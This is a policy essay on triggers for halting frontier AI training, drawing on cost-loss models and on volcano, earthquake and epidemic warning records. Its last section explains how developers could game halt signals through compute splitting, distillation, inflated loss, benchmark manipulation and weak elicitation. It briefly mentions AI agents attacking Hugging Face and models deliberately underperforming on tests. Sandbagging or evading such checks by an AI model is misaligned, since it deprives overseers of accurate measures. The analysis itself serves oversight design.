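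*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both kinds of learning in an economic model and finds that restraint now can be valuable because it preserves the option of stopping later. However, it judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from building them. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack weakens the first reason but supports the second, because OpenAI learned a lot from it.

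A halt may also be harder to reverse than the theory assumes. If governments create agencies to enforce it and voters get used to it, a one-year halt could last for decades, which would reduce its option value.

### When the loss has no limit

Some supporters of a halt think that losing control of AI could end humanity. If they treat that loss as infinite, C / L is zero, and any probability above zero justifies a halt. The 0.2% chance that remains after a reassuring test would be enough, and so would a chance of one in a trillion. A trigger would then be pointless, because the parties should have halted before measuring anything.

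One reply is that the benefits could be unlimited too. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. When γ is near 1, each doubling of someone's income adds about the same wellbeing. When γ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how much wellbeing extra income can add.

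| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | Same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

These answers become extreme when the stakes are unlimited. If γ is 1 or less and AI makes people infinitely rich, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. The acceptable risk falls to zero if γ is above 1, people give the distant future almost full weight, and AI doesn't lengthen lives. Jones finds the first result unappealing. The second has the same flaw, because in both cases one side of the comparison grows without limit and evidence no longer affects the answer.

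Another reply is that a halt may also affect humanity's survival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a safe superintelligence could reduce other threats, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer. Delay then lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the others. Evidence becomes relevant again, because extinction is possible with or without a halt and the parties can compare the probabilities. But even a tiny net reduction in extinction risk would still outweigh any ordinary loss, such as years without better medicine.

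The parties could also agree to ignore very small probabilities. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, but the choice might not matter much, since published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, a group of forecasters who gave 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's 75%. At these levels, a large but finite loss is enough to support a low threshold. Drafters can use a finite loss and count any extinction risk that the halt would add.

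### What a false halt costs

The most obvious drawback of a halt is that it delays AI's benefits. Gan models a strict programme in which developers spend a year using all their computing power for safety research, then resume development with the spare power still going to safety. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of it in the first two. They would lose less if a halt stopped only training, because they could keep using existing models.

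Delay may also lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could eventually prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. But only the deaths that AI would have prevented during the halt count against halting. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level general intelligence would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need long trials.

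Countries outside the agreement could gain ground, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival could catch up in about a year. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes a warning from AEI, an American think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". An international halt that included China would avoid that problem, but another country might still refuse to join. If that country built the dangerous model, the halt's members would have given up a lot without preventing the danger.

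*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a country's selfish interests if the harm it would suffer from an uncontrolled superintelligence outweighs what it could expect to gain from dominating its rivals. This gives countries a reason to join a moratorium, but a government that thinks a particular alarm is false will also expect little harm from continuing to train.

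False alarms can make people less willing to obey the next alarm. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the cost-loss rule for weather warnings and found that the best threshold can then be higher than C / L. Suppose that each false halt reduces the chance that states obey the next alarm by a fifth. After three false halts, that chance falls from 100% to 51%, and a signal that detects 90% of dangers leads to a halt in only 46% of them. Evidence from volcano, earthquake and epidemic warnings can help show how strongly people react to false alarms.

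Bostrom also warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a halt. AI could then advance suddenly when the halt ends, giving people less time to adapt than if development had continued steadily.

### When delay pays

Bostrom calculates a much higher acceptable risk than Jones does in most cases. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their expected lifespan if x, the chance that it kills everyone, satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

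These limits compare launching now with never launching. A temporary halt gives up much less, so a much smaller risk can justify it, provided that safety improves in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives the best waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
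| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

At a risk of 50%, the wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

All these figures count only people already alive. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that his narrower standard is correct. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept risks of a few percent,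 and that selfish people should accept more.

Gan provides a formula for the value of one more month of pause:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger from existing models during that month. Gan applies the formula to an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. Danger is measured on a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe is 1.386. At the start, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative shortly before month 16, because by then the models in use are very dangerous and less danger lies ahead. A late trigger could therefore do more harm than good if it stopped training but left the strongest models running.

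Bostrom and Gan disagree about the best time to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is as early as possible. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so he often favours developing it quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. Gan tests a similar idea by assuming that the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and that half of what researchers learn early becomes useless. The best time to start the pause then moves to month 9. The case for an early trigger therefore depends partly on whether today's safety research will still work on stronger models.

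### Which inputs are known

The cost of a halt is the easiest input to estimate, although part of it is a guess. Developers know what a delayed training run costs them and what customers pay, but nobody knows the value of the delayed discoveries.

Inspectors can estimate the false-alarm rate from existing AI models by counting how many would have set off a trigger without being dangerous. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, derives a limit on how often a risk rating will give a false alarm under normal conditions. To use this limit, a regulator would need to know which conditions count as normal, and these may change with each generation of AI models.

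Sensitivity is much harder to measure because measuring it requires dangerous cases. To be 95% confident that a signal catches at least 90% of dangerous models, inspectors would have to see it catch 29 in a row. *Removable Defects* finds that showing misses are rare enough takes a number of fatal examples proportional to the size of the loss. Nobody has such examples for an AI catastrophe. Inspectors can measure sensitivity for smaller dangers, such as break-ins on a practice network, but they would have to assume that the result holds for larger ones.

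The probability that the next generation is dangerous is a guess. The estimates Gan cites range from 5% to 75%, and they cover different events and periods. Small differences in the estimate can change the decision. In a simpler model with γ = 1, Jones finds that 40 years of AI-driven growth would be worth a 1% yearly risk of extinction, or a total risk of about one in three, but that a 2% yearly risk would justify stopping at once. He describes both yearly risks as "completely made up".

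The share of the loss that a halt would prevent is also unknown, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. But negotiators don't need to agree on every figure. With the invented signal, a government that puts the cost-loss ratio at 1% and another that puts it at 10% should each halt after an alarm and keep training without one, if they accept the same starting probability.

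## What volcano, earthquake and epidemic warnings show

Volcanologists, seismologists and health officials have acted on uncertain precursors for decades, and they can check afterwards whether disaster followed. Their records show how often such warnings are right, how governments respond to them, and whether people ignore later warnings after a false alarm.

### Three volcanoes

Magma rising under a volcano breaks rock, lifts the ground and releases gas. Volcanologists therefore watch for small earthquakes, swelling and sulphur dioxide, and call a marked increase in these signs unrest. Magma can stop rising and cool underground, so unrest often ends without an eruption.

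The US Geological Survey estimates that forecasts of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines saved at least 5,000 lives. After steam explosions in April, Philippine and American volcanologists installed instruments and drew up a five-level alert scale to show officials how soon an eruption might come. On 7 June they raised the alert to level 4, meaning that an eruption was possible within 24 hours. Tens of thousands of people had left by 15 June, when the volcano erupted in one of the largest eruptions of the century. Under the scale's rules, the scientists had to wait before lowering the alert level, in case the volcano had only gone quiet for a few days.

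In 1976, the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe also acted early, but the eruption they feared never came. The volcano La Soufrière began throwing out steam and old rock in July. Some scientists believed that the ash contained fresh magma, a sign that a much more violent eruption might follow, but others publicly disputed this. In August the authorities moved about 70,000 people away, most of them for more than three months. Later study of the ash did not support the claim about fresh magma.

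Officials in Colombia had good information about the Nevado del Ruiz volcano but didn't act on it in time. The volcano showed unrest for about a year before it erupted on 13 November 1985, and a hazard map from the month before showed that mudflows could reach the town of Armero. The eruption was fairly small, but it melted part of the summit ice and caused a mudflow that took more than two hours to reach Armero, where it killed over 20,000 people. Many of them could have walked to higher ground if someone had ordered them to leave. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who studied the disaster, concluded that officials had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

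### How accurate alert levels have been

Many countries now use scales like Pinatubo's. Between 1990 and 2013, observatories in 11 countries had alert levels in place for 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes:

| What the observatory did | Share of eruptions |
|---|---|
| Never raised the level | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | 39% |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 3% |
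| Raised it before the eruption, but not to a high level | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level before the eruption | 5% |

Only 19% of the eruptions began while a warning of any kind was in force. Most of the eruptions were small, and small ones may give few signs. The share was about 30% for larger eruptions. Better instruments also helped, with the share rising from 14% at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby to 43% at those with three or four and better measurements of gas and ground movement.

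False alarms were common too. In about a third of all alerts, the observatory later lowered the level without an eruption. Of the alerts that didn't come too late, a little over a third were followed by an eruption while still in force. Nobody counted the episodes of unrest that passed without an alert, so these figures can't give a strict false-alarm rate. But observatories missed eruptions far more often than they lowered an alert too soon, which suggests that they should have raised levels more readily. Their alerts became more frequent and somewhat more accurate over the period.

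### How sure officials should be before an evacuation

Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, applies the cost-loss rule to evacuations. The important quantity is the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the volcano erupted. In simplified form, evacuation pays when:

p > C / (d × V)

Here p is the probability of an eruption, C is the cost of evacuating one person, d is the share of people who would die in an eruption if they stayed, and V is the value the government puts on saving a life. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) calls C / V the "break-even" probability of fatality.

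Suppose that evacuating one person costs $2,000 and the government values a life at $5 million. If an eruption would kill a tenth of those who stayed, the government should evacuate when the probability of an eruption passes 0.4%. If it would kill only one in a hundred, the threshold is 4%. Of the evacuations ordered at a 4% probability, 24 out of 25 would turn out to be unnecessary, so a false alarm doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

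The cost of an evacuation rises the longer people stay away. At $20,000 per person, the two thresholds become 4% and 40%. An evacuation like Guadeloupe's could be right in August and hard to justify by November on the same evidence, so officials need to keep repeating the calculation. An AI halt would have the same problem, since a month without frontier training costs much less than a year.

The rule also depends on how quickly people can leave. Officials can wait until they are almost certain if a village can empty in a few hours, but they have to decide sooner for a large city. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) combines eruption forecasts with this kind of cost-benefit analysis, using Mount Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, two volcanic areas near Naples, as its case study. An earlier article, *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*,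 argues for quantitative rules that outsiders can see and test. Officials in Guadeloupe had to choose between scientists who disagreed, with no rule for how much certainty they needed.

### Earthquakes with and without foreshocks

Earthquakes have no precursor as reliable as volcanic unrest. Some large earthquakes follow smaller ones, called foreshocks, but most small earthquakes don't lead to anything larger. Nobody can tell that an earthquake is a foreshock until the larger one happens.

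One successful warning does not show that a warning method is reliable, as two earthquakes in China illustrate. In February 1975, a burst of small earthquakes near Haicheng led local officials to move many people out of their homes, and a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck soon afterwards. About 2,000 people died, probably far fewer than if everyone had stayed indoors. In July 1976, an earthquake of similar size hit Tangshan without clear foreshocks, and the official death toll was about 242,000.

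In Italy, the problem was that an official reassured the public. Small earthquakes had shaken the town of L'Aquila for months when scientists met officials there on 31 March 2009. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said in a television interview that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people. A court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. Two years later, appeal judges acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two.

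Italy put the scientists on trial over what they and De Bernardinis had told the public, although newspapers abroad often reported that the charge was failing to predict an earthquake. A large earthquake was unlikely that week, and the scientists could have said so and given a probability. Instead, the public heard an official say that the tremors made people safer.

### Japan's megaquake advisories

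Japan does publish a number. The Nankai Trough, off its southern coast, has produced earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more every 100 to 200 years. Since 2019 the government has had two levels of alert for it, and Fukushima (2024), in *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024 against Nankai megathrust earthquakes*, explains that officials set the criteria in advance. The Cabinet Office's *初めての「南海トラフ地震臨時情報」を受けての防災対応に関する検証と改善* (2026), a government review, gives the odds:

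| Level | Main trigger | Chance of a huge earthquake within a week | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | An earthquake of magnitude 7.0 to just under 8.0 in or near the zone | One in several hundred | People check their supplies and get ready to leave quickly |
| Warning | An earthquake of magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | Between one in ten and one in twenty | People who could not outrun a tsunami also leave for a week |

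Unusually slow slipping along the plate boundary can also lead to an advisory.

The government used the system for the first time on 8 August 2024. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck at 16:42, a panel of experts met at 17:30, and the advisory came out at 19:15. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報（巨大地震注意）について* (2024) gives the evidence for the advisory. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or more worldwide between 1904 and 2014, six were followed within seven days by an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area. That is 0.4%, compared with a chance of about 0.1% in an ordinary week at the Nankai Trough.

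Officials asked for very little because the odds were low. Kagawa Prefecture's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報（巨大地震注意）の発表について* (2024) told residents to carry on with daily life while securing their furniture, checking escape routes and keeping an emergency bag ready. ARY News' *Japan warns of 'huge' earthquake after powerful tremor* (2026) reports a government estimate that a Nankai earthquake and tsunami could kill as many as 298,000 people. If better preparation saved a tenth of them, an advisory issued at a 0.4% chance of that disaster would save about 120 lives on average. That would justify checking furniture and supplies, but not evacuating the coast.

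It's doubtful that the advisory achieved that much. A University of Tokyo survey of 5,600 people, reported in Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024), found that 83% had heard about it, but only about 20% had checked their food and water, and 21% had done nothing in particular. Naoya Sekiya of the university thought the public had paid more attention to the advice to live normally than to the call for caution. Another survey, in Ohtani and Hayashi's *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, found that the advisory had little effect on how prepared people were.

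More than 60% of municipalities said they, too, had been confused about how to respond, according to Jiji Press' *市町村「制度認知せず」12% 南海トラフ臨時情報*. Some railways slowed or cancelled trains. Some people bought up rice and cancelled holidays, and one local hotel union put its members' losses at 140 million yen (about $948,000), according to The Korea Times (2024). The government has since promised clearer announcements and published examples of what local authorities did to help others plan.

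Some seismologists doubted that this earthquake should have triggered a warning. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024), in *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?*, note that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 strike that spot roughly every 30 years, and that none is known to have preceded a great Nankai earthquake. They calculate that the latest one added almost no stress to the section that broke in 1946. If it had struck in that section, they would have supported an advisory or even a stronger alert. The worldwide odds may therefore have been too high for this earthquake, but adjusting them would have required experts to agree on local geology in a few hours. The preset rule avoided that argument but gave a less accurate probability.

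Toda and colleagues also note that the danger declines gradually, so nothing in particular changes after seven days. The government still ends an advisory after a week, which means it does not have to determine when the danger is over.

Japan has a similar system for its northern coast, where the stated odds of a megaquake are 1% in the week after a large earthquake. The agency issued advisories in December 2025 and April 2026. The December advisory required no evacuations or school closures, according to *Earthquake Advisory* (2025). No megaquake followed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan issues advisory for risk of mega-quake after 7.5-magnitude earthquake* (2026). The agency lifted the April advisory after a week.

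All three advisories so far have passed without a megaquake, which would happen about 98% of the time if the stated odds are correct. At 1% each, the agency would have to issue 69 advisories to have an even chance of a megaquake following at least one. People can't judge a low-probability warning by counting false alarms in a few cases, and if an AI body issued one every year or two, people couldn't judge its warnings that way for decades.

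### Epidemics

The first sign of a pandemic is usually a handful of people with an unfamiliar infection. Health officials worry more when the infection starts to pass from person to person. Most such signs are not followed by a pandemic. The H5N1 strain of bird flu, for example, has infected more than 900 people since 2003 without causing one.

In early 1976, a new swine flu spread among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole population. The campaign began in October and reached more than 40 million people. By then nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base. Officials stopped the campaign in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis, which the vaccine caused in roughly one in 100,000 recipients.

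Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to use it. Officials had to order the vaccine early because production took months, but they could have waited for evidence of spread before injecting anyone. Countries in an AI agreement could similarly prepare everything needed for a halt on weak evidence, but require stronger evidence before starting one.

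Critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of overreacting to H1N1 flu in 2009 and of responding too slowly to Ebola in 2014. WHO declared the H1N1 pandemic in June 2009 under a scale that measured how far a virus had spread but not how many people it killed. Governments bought large stocks of vaccine, and the virus turned out milder than many had feared. Politicians and journalists accused WHO of exaggerating the threat and pointed to advisers with ties to drug companies. A review committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for failing to measure severity. A trigger for halting AI training based only on compute would similarly not measure what a model can do.

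WHO responded too slowly to Ebola in West Africa. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that it was out of control. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000. Internal messages later showed that officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. An independent panel blamed the delay partly on WHO's rules, which allowed it to declare only a full emergency or none, and recommended adding an intermediate level.

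Those rules, the International Health Regulations, separate reporting from declaring. A government has 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak, using four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government has to notify WHO within 24 hours. Governments have to report a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human flu, without applying this test. WHO's director-general then consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an emergency. If an emergency is declared, WHO issues recommendations, which governments can legally ignore.

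Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. The amendments added a "pandemic emergency" above the existing level, but not the lower level that the Ebola panel had wanted. WHO can declare a pandemic emergency when a disease is at high risk of spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, even if it has not yet done so. States have therefore accepted that an international body may declare its most serious emergency on the basis of precursors. They have not agreed that the declaration should force them to act, as a halt to frontier AI training would.

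### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Tornado warnings provide the most evidence on how false alarms affect responses to later warnings, because the United States issues thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. In support of this, a 2015 survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter.

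JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such effect in 2019, after surveying more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people sheltered, and most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found a similar result for hurricanes when they studied South Carolina after two evacuations in 1996 for storms that hit elsewhere. The false alarms had little influence on whether people would leave the next time.

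The studies disagree on whether false alarms reduce compliance, but none suggests a drop as large as in the earlier example, where each false halt cut compliance by a fifth. At that rate, ten false alarms would reduce compliance to 11%, and many American counties have had more than ten false tornado warnings.

That is only modestly reassuring for an AI agreement. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour, while a halt could cost companies billions of dollars, and a few governments that have lawyers and rivals would decide whether to comply. Officials may also react more strongly to false alarms than the public does. The head of the American disease control agency lost his job soon after the swine flu campaign, and Colombian officials delayed at Nevado del Ruiz partly because they feared being wrong.

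### What an AI agreement can borrow

In Japan's earthquake warning system, officials choose the criteria years in advance, experts decide whether an earthquake meets them, and a minister tells the public what to do. In 2024 the experts made their decision in less than two hours because they did not have to decide how much danger was acceptable. An AI agreement could divide the work the same way, with inspectors reporting what a model can do and governments deciding whether to halt training.

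It is hard to keep the assessment of a hazard separate from the decision about how to respond when everyone knows what a finding will lead to. At Mount Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, volcanologists kept the alert below the highest level even when ash rose 7 to 10 km, because the eruption posed little risk to people on the ground. They waited until an evacuation would be proportionate. That may have been sensible, but it meant that the alert level reflected a judgment about evacuation as well as the state of the volcano. Inspectors whose finding would stop AI training worldwide would be under much more pressure to hold back. An agreement could reduce this pressure by requiring them to publish their estimate before anyone discusses the response.

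Graded levels let officials ask for minor precautions when the odds of disaster are low, as Japan does, and Pinatubo's scale gave people time to prepare for the next step. But countries would have to share one scale for AI, and volcanologists have not managed this. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the World Organization of Volcano Observatories (WOVO), explains that volcanoes, monitoring and local needs differ too much. The exception is the colour code for aviation, because pilots need the same information about every volcano, namely whether there may be ash in the air. An AI scale would similarly be easier to agree on if it covered one danger and one use.

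Stating a probability is harder, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the 1,437 earthquakes Japan can count. If 100 frontier models had caused no catastrophe, the chance of the next one causing one would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But that assumes the next model is like the others, and frontier developers are trying to make it more capable. Any figure would therefore have to come from expert judgement. Inspectors should still publish one, because a reader can challenge "2%" much more easily than "elevated risk", and because an official at L'Aquila turned a vague assessment into reassurance.

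The largest difference between evacuating people from a volcano and halting AI training is that only the halt is meant to prevent the danger itself. An evacuation doesn't affect whether the volcano erupts, so everyone in Guadeloupe could see that the feared eruption had not come. A successful halt may look exactly like a false alarm. Even if half of all halts prevented a disaster, the public record might show only that training stopped and no disaster followed. Governments would therefore have to judge each halt by the evidence available when it began, and preserve that evidence, including the models that set off the alarm. AI developers can also change what inspectors measure, a problem that volcano monitoring doesn't have.

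## How developers and states could game the signals

Unlike a volcano's tremors, the precursor signals from AI training can change because officials act on them. A company that would lose billions of dollars in a halt has a strong reason to keep its readings below the threshold. It can comply with the rule by training a weaker model, or it can game the signal by arranging for a lower reading without making the model less dangerous.

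### Why a measure gets worse once it becomes a rule

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal are only loosely related. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some tall people who play badly, and a regulator who picks models by compute gets some large ones that are harmless.
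- Extremal: the relationship breaks down outside the range in which people observed it. Loss may track ability in past models and stop doing so at levels nobody has reached.
- Causal: changing the measure doesn't change the goal. More capable models get higher test scores, but lowering a score doesn't make a model less capable.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal manipulates the measure.

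Statistics can partly correct for a loose relationship. It helps much less against an opponent, who can adapt to the correction.

Gaming also makes a signal less informative, whether or not it fires. In the earlier example, 2% of generations of models are dangerous, and the signal detects 90% of the dangerous ones but also fires for 10% of the safe ones. If it doesn't fire, the chance of danger falls to about 0.2%. If developers hide half of the dangerous generations it would have caught, the chance of danger without an alarm is 1.2%, about five times as high. The chance that an alarm is right also falls from 16% to 8%, because half of the true alarms disappear while the false ones continue.

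El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not especially rare.

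Developers might respond to a loss limit by wasting effort to make their loss look worse, or by switching to a more dangerous kind of training. Jared Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning concerns the second response. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Competition makes gaming harder to resist, because a company that reports honestly may have to stop while its rivals continue. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) argues that any measure used to decide a competition becomes a target for competitors. The damage can stay hidden as long as people keep judging the system by the same measure.

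### Chips, French firms and diesel cars

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that were above one limit for computing power and another for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept the computing power of its A100 almost unchanged, slowed the connection, and announced the result as the A800 about a month later. It did the same with the faster H100. The government dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for the new rule:

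| Chip | Relevant limit | Chip's figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 gigabytes per second (2022 rule) | 400 |
| H800 | 600 gigabytes per second (2022 rule) | 400 |
| H20 | 2,400 on a score for computing power (2023 rule) | 2,368 |

All of these sales were legal. During the year it took the government to close the first gap, Chinese companies bought chips that were still very useful for training. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, about 18 months after the second rule, and allowed sales again that summer.

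Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In 2012 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated that the extra rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. If a cost that small can cause so much clustering just below a threshold, the threat of a halt to training could cause far more.

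Some of the French firms that cluster just below 50 employees may be underreporting their size. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, of France's statistics institute, found that the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees was much smaller in payroll records than in firms' tax returns. Inspectors could look for a similar cluster of training runs just below a compute limit and check the reports against electricity bills and chip records.

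Volkswagen broke the law by fitting its diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million of these cars worldwide, starting with the 2009 model year in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The laboratory test was accurate, but it measured the cars in a state that drivers hardly ever experienced.

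### Compute and pretraining loss

A developer could keep its main run just below a compute limit and make up the difference in other ways, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below US export limits. It could also report one long run as several smaller ones, or describe part of the work as research or routine further training. Splitting a run can make training less efficient, but that would hurt the developer much less than stopping.

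Distillation is harder to deal with, because the small model gets some of its ability from a larger one whose compute may not be reported. Suppose a developer trained a large model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP before a limit of 10^24 FLOP took effect. If it then uses that model's output to train a small one with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the new run is within the limit, even though the two runs together used more than 30 times the limit.

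Loss gives developers more room to game the signal, because they only need to make the number worse. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that at once, but they would find it harder to judge a company that changed its tokenizer or trained its models to predict several tokens at a time, since it might have good technical reasons for doing so.

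A developer that chose its own test text could also report a high loss for a strong model by picking text unlike the model's training data. OpenAI acknowledges that its own codebase is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

Developers can also shift capability gains to a later stage of training, as OpenAI did with o1. OpenAI had commercial reasons for this, but a loss limit would have given every developer another reason to do the same.

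### Benchmarks

Companies normally want high benchmark scores because customers and investors compare them. A halt trigger would give companies a reason to want low scores on the tests inspectors use. Most of the evidence so far comes from companies trying to score well, but it gives an idea of how much a score can change while a model's ability stays the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. Each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, which means those tasks were in its training data. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the problems come from public code that many developers train on.

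The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, often tests that rejected correct fixes. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were therefore flawed, so a model that had seen none of the answers might not have scored much above 84%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already stopped using the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the record of past changes to the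 code.

This copying may have a large effect on scores. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports a test by the coding company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with access to the record and the open internet, and 73.0% after Cursor sealed the record and restricted internet access. If the threshold for a halt had been 80%, these access settings would have determined whether frontier training stopped.

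Leaked test answers raise scores, so they tend to cause false alarms, but selective reporting can push a score either way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would score about two standard deviations above the average and the worst about two below. A company trying to avoid a halt could publish the lowest score.

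### Component tasks

The result of a component test depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out what a model can do. They can give it better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or some further training. A developer that wanted a low result could do less of this without falsifying anything, and an outsider who saw only the score couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the evaluators hadn't tried hard enough to elicit it. A model may also underperform on its own initiative.

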